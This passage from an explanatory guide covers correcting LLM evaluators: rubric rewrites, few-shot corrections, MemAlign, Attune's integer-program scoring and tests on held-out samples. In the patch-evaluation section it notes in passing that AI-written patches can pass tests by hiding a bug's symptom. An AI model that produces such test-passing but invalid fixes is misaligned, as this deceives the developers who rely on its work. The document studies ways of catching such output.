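The tool's scores can also mislead, because they measure how often a judge gives the expected grade, not how often an alteration changes its grade. If the expected grade is 3, a judge that gives an essay a 4 both before and after someone adds blank lines will fail the test. Formatting seems to have made little difference on the student essays, although Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting hurt the judges' performance more than changes in wording. The judges were already disagreeing with the expected grades on unaltered copies, matching them only 37.5% of the time, compared with 35%, 40% and 52.5% for copies with three kinds of altered layout.

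## Making a correction change the evaluator

A reviewer can override a wrong verdict, but this fixes the record only for that output. The evaluator will make the same mistake on the next similar output unless someone also changes its instructions, its examples or the rules that produce its scores.

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring AI applications, treats correcting a score and changing the evaluator as separate steps. LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* explains how a reviewer can override a score by clicking on it and typing a new one, with an optional explanation. These corrections affect later verdicts only if the developer has set up the evaluator to use them as examples.

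### Rewriting the criterion

When the wording is at fault, as it was with "Biased", the obvious repair is to rewrite it, but the new wording also applies to outputs that the evaluator already graded correctly. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an evaluator that gives too many 4s. Raising the requirements for a 4 correctly lowers some overrated answers to 3, but it can also lower answers that deserved a 4.

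Editing one criterion can even change the evaluator's verdicts on the others. If the evaluator grades several criteria in one prompt, its verdict on one can depend on which others are in the prompt. This effect is known as rubric interference, and *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to train judges to avoid it. A developer who changes one criterion should therefore recheck the verdicts on all of them.

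The same rubric edit can raise one model's agreement with human scores and lower another's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added background and three sample essays to the criteria for grading student essays. For word choice scores in one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

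It is also hard to know which part of a rubric to rewrite. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, disagreement among judges was a poor guide to where the rubric departed from human opinion. A model rewrote either the clauses the judges disputed most or the same number chosen at random from those they disputed less. On news summaries, the judges' combined scores correlated slightly better with the experts' after the random rewrites (0.516) than after the targeted ones (0.494), though the difference could be chance.

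Staff on a bioinformatics course compared GPT-4o's scores with a teaching assistant's on a sample of submissions, reworded ambiguous criteria, and ran the evaluator on the sample again. According to *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), one round was often enough to correct most of the systematic errors. Rerunning the same submissions can confirm that known errors are gone, but it can't show how the evaluator will score other answers under the new wording.

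### Fifty rubrics drafted by a model

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of human editing on a rubric. They worked at Google on software patches written by an AI system. A patch can pass the relevant test without fixing the bug, for example by hiding the symptom, so someone still has to judge whether it is valid.

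For each of 50 bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the bug report and the correct fix, then drafted a rubric with the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One developer edited the draft and another checked the edits.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. The median edit amounted to 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. They deleted text from 39 rubrics, reworded parts of 14 and added to only 3. In 31 rubrics they removed requirements that a valid fix didn't need to meet, such as keeping changes minimal. In 10 they loosened requirements that only the original fix would have satisfied, and in 9 they corrected factual errors, such as a wrong account of the bug's cause. The other edits clarified the scope of the fix (6 rubrics) or made the format and terms consistent (5).

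Gemini then judged 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. Three of the researchers independently labeled each patch using the edited rubric, without seeing Gemini's verdicts, and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers also ran Gemini with the unedited drafts and with two other kinds of guidance. The table gives Gemini's agreement with the human consensus. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

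| What the evaluator was given | Kappa | Accuracy | Valid patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 0.57 | 78% | 93% |
| Unedited draft | 0.38 | 70% | 66% |
| Unedited draft, written without a template | 0.29 | 62% | 82% |
| Correct fix only, no rubric | 0.39 | 69% | 84% |

On the 81 patches that all three people had given the same label before any discussion, kappa was 0.75 with the edited rubrics and 0.52 with the draft rubrics.

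Editing the rubrics helped mainly by making the evaluator less strict. The reported rates imply that it rejected 15 of the 44 valid patches with the draft rubrics but only 3 with the edited ones, while the number of invalid patches it accepted rose from 19 to 22. The share of accepted patches that were valid rose from 60% to 65% only because the evaluator accepted more valid patches. Shi and colleagues instead infer from this rise that the edits corrected faults that had led the evaluator to accept invalid patches.

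The comparison also favors the edited rubrics because the people whose labels served as the standard used those rubrics when labeling. In a preliminary study, three people each judged the same 52 patches twice, once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's. Each person's two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, so whether a person calls a patch valid depends heavily on the rubric. If an editor had deleted an important requirement, both the human labels and the evaluator's verdicts would probably have reflected the mistake.

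Asking people to judge without a shared rubric is difficult too, since the three people agreed poorly with each other (0.31) when they used their own rubrics. Developers who had seen neither version of the rubric could have discussed each patch until they agreed, which would have been slower but fairer.

### Corrected verdicts as examples

A reviewer who can't put a standard into words can give the evaluator examples of it, as Evalet's users did by marking text to approve, reject or ignore. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes a common way to do this. Each time a reviewer corrects a score, LangSmith stores the output with the new score and any explanation, then inserts stored examples into the grader prompt. By default it inserts five, chosen at random if there are more. After 50 corrections, each has a one-in-ten chance of being in the prompt, so the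 evaluator may repeat a mistake that the reviewer has already corrected.

Databricks' *MemAlign* tries to avoid this by storing each correction in two forms. A model turns the reviewer's explanation into a general guideline, and every guideline goes into the prompt. The system also keeps the example and retrieves it when judging a similar output. In the company's own tests, with GPT-4.1-mini and up to 50 examples, the evaluator often matched the expected verdict on more than 90% of the examples it had been given. This test is fairly easy because the evaluator can retrieve the answer. On new examples, MemAlign beat automatic prompt optimizers at judging whether answers were correct and roughly tied with them on the other tasks.

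With five or fewer examples, written explanations worked slightly better than corrected labels alone. Users can delete old records, which should help when their criteria have drifted.

However, corrections make an unbalanced set of examples. When a reviewer corrects an output that was wrongly marked as a failure, it becomes an example of a pass. Most EvalGen users looked for mistakes only among outputs that had failed a check. If their corrections had gone into a grader prompt, nearly every example would have been a pass.

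This could make an evaluator too lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave an LLM judge four examples of graded answers to questions about videos and varied how many of the four were acceptances. Two people who hadn't seen the verdicts labeled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model broke ties.

| Acceptances among the four examples | Answers accepted, first dataset | Answers accepted, second dataset |
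|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When three of its examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 66 answers in the first dataset that people had rejected and rejected only 7 that they had accepted. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it also covered a different mix of question types, which may explain some of the jump. Still, balancing the examples takes little effort, and MLflow, an open-source toolkit that includes MemAlign, recommends a mix of positive and negative labels.

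Reviewers' own mistakes can also end up in the prompt, and they are much more common among corrections than among a reviewer's judgments overall. The hypothetical reviewer who checked 1,000 verdicts fixed 50 wrong ones and changed 45 correct ones to wrong, so 47% of the 95 corrections were mistakes. Adding all 95 to the prompt would teach the evaluator almost as many mistakes as improvements.

The TREC assessors might have done worse, since many of their changes to GPT-4o's labels seem to have been mistakes. If a tool also stores accepted verdicts as examples, those examples will include errors that anchored reviewers let through. A second person checking each correction before it goes into the prompt would catch some of the mistaken ones. Checking 95 corrections takes far less time than checking 1,000 verdicts.

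Wrong examples may do less harm than this suggests. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary classification tasks, which found that the balance of labels among the examples influenced models more than whether each label was correct. But that work used older models, and a wrong label might have more influence when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

### Explicit rules

Software can apply an explicit rule the same way every time, but the rule covers only the cases its author thought of. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 37 people with no programming experience built filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labeling examples to train a classifier, writing rules based on key phrases, and writing prompts for a language model. The researchers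 tested each person's filters on 100 comments that the same person had labeled beforehand.

The prompts caught 23 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than the rules did, with about the same precision. But they stopped improving early, reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. People tended to add instructions for new kinds of unwanted comments instead of making their existing instructions more specific, which they found harder. As a result, neither prompts nor rules got much better at leaving acceptable comments alone.

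*Who's Keeping Score?* describes Attune, a scoring tool that combines rules with a model's judgment. Before building Attune, the researchers watched 12 practitioners with experience of LLM evaluators try to correct scores by chatting with an assistant. GPT-4.1 scored the records, which were patient notes, essays, products or résumés. After each request, the assistant rewrote the scoring prompt and GPT-4.1 scored every record again.

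The effects were hard to predict. One participant wanted a local change, but the model rescored everything. Another expected a broad change and found that it affected very few résumés. A third complained of getting a different distribution of scores from the same prompt. Some of this unpredictability may have come from the assistant, which rewrote the whole prompt each time. The researchers did not count how often requests had the wrong effect.

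### How Attune turns corrections into constraints

Attune doesn't ask the model for scores directly. It works them out in five steps:

1. The model compares pairs of records and says which should score higher, or calls a tie, with reasons.
2. It merges the reasons into a list of criteria, such as "Unresponsive" for patients in an emergency.
3. It records a value for every criterion on every record, for example whether each patient is unresponsive.
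4. An optimizer assigns the scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible.
5. The tool searches for combinations of criteria that are typical of each score and displays them as rules.

Step 4 is an integer program. Let s_A and s_B be the scores of two records, and let v be 1 if the scores contradict the comparison between them and 0 if they don't. When the model has said that A should score higher, the constraint is

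s_A − s_B ≥ 1 − M·v, with M = highest score − lowest score + 1

On a scale from 1 to 4, M is 4. If v = 0, A must score at least one point more than B. If v = 1, the difference only has to be at least −3, which is always true, so the optimizer can ignore the comparison, but doing so adds a penalty. The optimizer minimizes the total penalty, counting contradicted ties double. The penalties are necessary because the model's comparisons can form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

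Attune treats a reviewer's correction as a constraint that the optimizer must satisfy. Suppose a clinician drags a patient with breathing trouble from a score of 1 to 3. Attune fixes that score at 3 and reruns the optimizer. If the model had rated two other patients as equally badly hurt, leaving them at 1 would now contradict those ties, so their scores tend to rise too. The reviewer can also restrict a record to a range of scores, fix the score of every record that matches a rule, add or remove criteria, or request an overall distribution of scores. An assistant turns requests in ordinary language into these actions and shows the reviewer the plan for approval.

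The constraints guarantee that a correction holds for the corrected record, but not that it carries over to the right other records. For example, a rule about unresponsive patients works only if the model has correctly recorded which patients are unresponsive. The researchers caution that the displayed rules are patterns in the scores and may not be the real reasons for them. The method also needs many comparisons. The paper says that Attune compares a quarter of all possible pairs, but its formula gives about half, so scoring 500 records takes between 31,000 and 63,000 comparisons.

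### Accuracy on three tasks

The researchers tested Attune on 86 emergency patients, 500 student essays and 500 products from a furniture search, all already scored by people. They compared it with GEPA, a program that automatically improves prompts. Each system ran first without feedback, then with one of three kinds of feedback: one correct example for each score, the true distribution of scores, or the dataset's scoring rules. The table shows how often each system's score exactly matched the human score.

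| Task and method | No feedback | Examples | Distribution | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, prompt | 36% | 46% | 44% | 78% |
| Patients, Attune | 60% | 63% | 58% | 86% |
| Essays, prompt | 12% | 31% | 46% | 41% |
| Essays, Attune | 18% | 43% | 61% | 58% |
| Products, prompt | 54% | 54% | 52% | 56% |
| Products, Attune | 56% | 57% | 64% | 62% |

Attune was more accurate in all 12 comparisons. The evidence is mixed on whether it is also easier to steer, meaning that it improves more from the same feedback. On essays and products, it gained more than the prompt did from every kind of feedback. On patients, it gained less each time. The rules added 26 points for Attune and 42 for the prompt, and the true distribution made Attune slightly worse. Attune's advantage on patients came mostly from comparing them with each other before anyone gave feedback.

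The feedback wasn't quite equal, either. The researchers translated each dataset's rules into Attune's criteria by hand, and their essay criteria reserved the top two scores for essays that addressed both sides, which the original rules didn't require. Attune also had a small advantage because it always scores the examples correctly. On the patient dataset, the examples are 4 of the 86 patients, and the researchers don't say whether they excluded them when calculating accuracy. If they included them, much of the 3-point gain on patients could come from the examples. A real user also wouldn't know the true distribution of scores in advance.

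### Eight experts and their trust

In the final study, eight people used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each on a task from their own field. They were an emergency surgeon, a healthcare compliance specialist, a real-estate lawyer, three teaching assistants and two people who evaluate AI systems. Nobody used a second tool for comparison.

Participants first read some records and checked the criteria. Most added one or two criteria or deleted one to three. The surgeon, for example, added age, because blood loss is more dangerous for a child. After that, participants rarely returned to the criteria and spent most of their time on the scores and rules. Everyone made one to three requests through the chat assistant, and four people set a target distribution.

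Participants quickly came to trust the criteria during this first inspection, although the researchers didn't time it. Most considered the list complete. Some added a criterion of their own, saw that no record met it, and were reassured that Attune had missed nothing. But they would have seen the same result if the model had failed to recognize the new criterion. Participants also trusted the assistant's plans because they could see what would change before it happened. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control 4 out of 5.

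The study did not test this trust against correct answers. Clinicians had already scored the patients in the triage task, but the paper doesn't compare participants' final scores with the clinicians' scores. While making changes, each participant could check the evaluator only against three to eight records they had scored themselves. Even without any changes, an evaluator that is right 60% of the time, as Attune was on patients before feedback, would match a person on all three of three randomly chosen records 22% of the time. The researchers leave measuring trust and over-reliance to future work.

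The lists may not have been complete, at least for essays. When four models each derived criteria from the same records, pairs of models shared 84% of their criteria for patients but only 53% for essays. Much of the difference came from how finely the models divided the same qualities, so the lower overlap doesn't prove that any list left out something important. The models also disagreed about the essays' scores, with an average kappa of 0.18.

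Participants also wanted different kinds of rules. The surgeon needed exceptions, since altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant wanted to add and subtract points. Several people wanted to edit a criterion's definition, but Attune had no way to do this, so some deleted criteria and added them again.

### Testing a fix

To check whether any correction worked, the developer can run the evaluator before and after the change on the known errors that prompted it and on a random sample of outputs that nobody used while working on the fix. A person labels the sample without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, which avoids anchoring. Running the old version twice also helps, since some verdicts may change by chance.

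Overall accuracy isn't enough, because corrections can offset new errors. Pu and colleagues therefore measure two rates for every edit: the share of wrong verdicts it corrects, C, and the share of right verdicts it spoils, D. C and D replace the detection rate and the false-correction rate in the formula for accuracy after review.

In RubricWorld, a language model proposes edits to the evaluator. The system accepts an edit only if a test on fresh answers shows, with statistical confidence, that it corrects at least 80% of the evaluator's wrong judgments and makes at most 8% of its correct judgments wrong. Edits accepted this way raised GPT-5-mini's exact agreement with human scores on one set of essays from 18.2% to 46.7%. These limits suit a poor evaluator, but an edit with exactly those rates would lower the accuracy of a 92% accurate evaluator to 91%.

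Such a test also needs a lot of labels. To be 95% confident that C is at least 80%, a developer needs 14 errors, even if the fix corrects them all. If the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, finding 14 errors in a random sample takes about 140 labeled outputs. Showing that D is at most 8% takes 36 verdicts that were right before the fix, all of which must stay right after it. A small team can usually label enough outputs for the second test, but may not manage the first.

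In an invented example, the news engineer finds three sentences that the evaluator labeled "Non-biased", although they mention both sides of a dispute and favor one. The engineer changes the definition of "Biased" to "favoring one side, group, or outcome" and reruns the evaluator on these sentences and on 100 others that a colleague has labeled.

| | Right before the fix | Right after the fix |
|---|---|---|
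| 3 known errors | 0 | 3 |
| 100 held-out sentences | 92 | 88 |

The fix corrects all three known errors, but on the held-out sentences it corrects none of the eight errors and creates four new ones. An engineer who checked only the known errors would conclude that the fix had worked. The four new errors are all on sentences that neutrally report that a court ruled for one side, which the evaluator now labels as biased.

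Across all 103 sentences, the number of right verdicts falls only from 92 to 91, but this understates the damage. The engineer went looking for the three known errors, so they don't show how common that kind of mistake is. The held-out sentences are a random sample, and they suggest about 40 new errors per 1,000 sentences. This estimate is rough, because even if the new wording were no better or worse than the old, four changed verdicts would all be for the worse one time in 16.

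The four sentences share an obvious cause, so the engineer can read them without waiting for more data. The next version of the definition could say that reporting a decision in someone's favor isn't bias unless the writer endorses it. The engineer should then rerun the evaluator on the three known errors and the four new ones, and ask the colleague to label another 100 sentences, because the first 100 have influenced the definition's wording.
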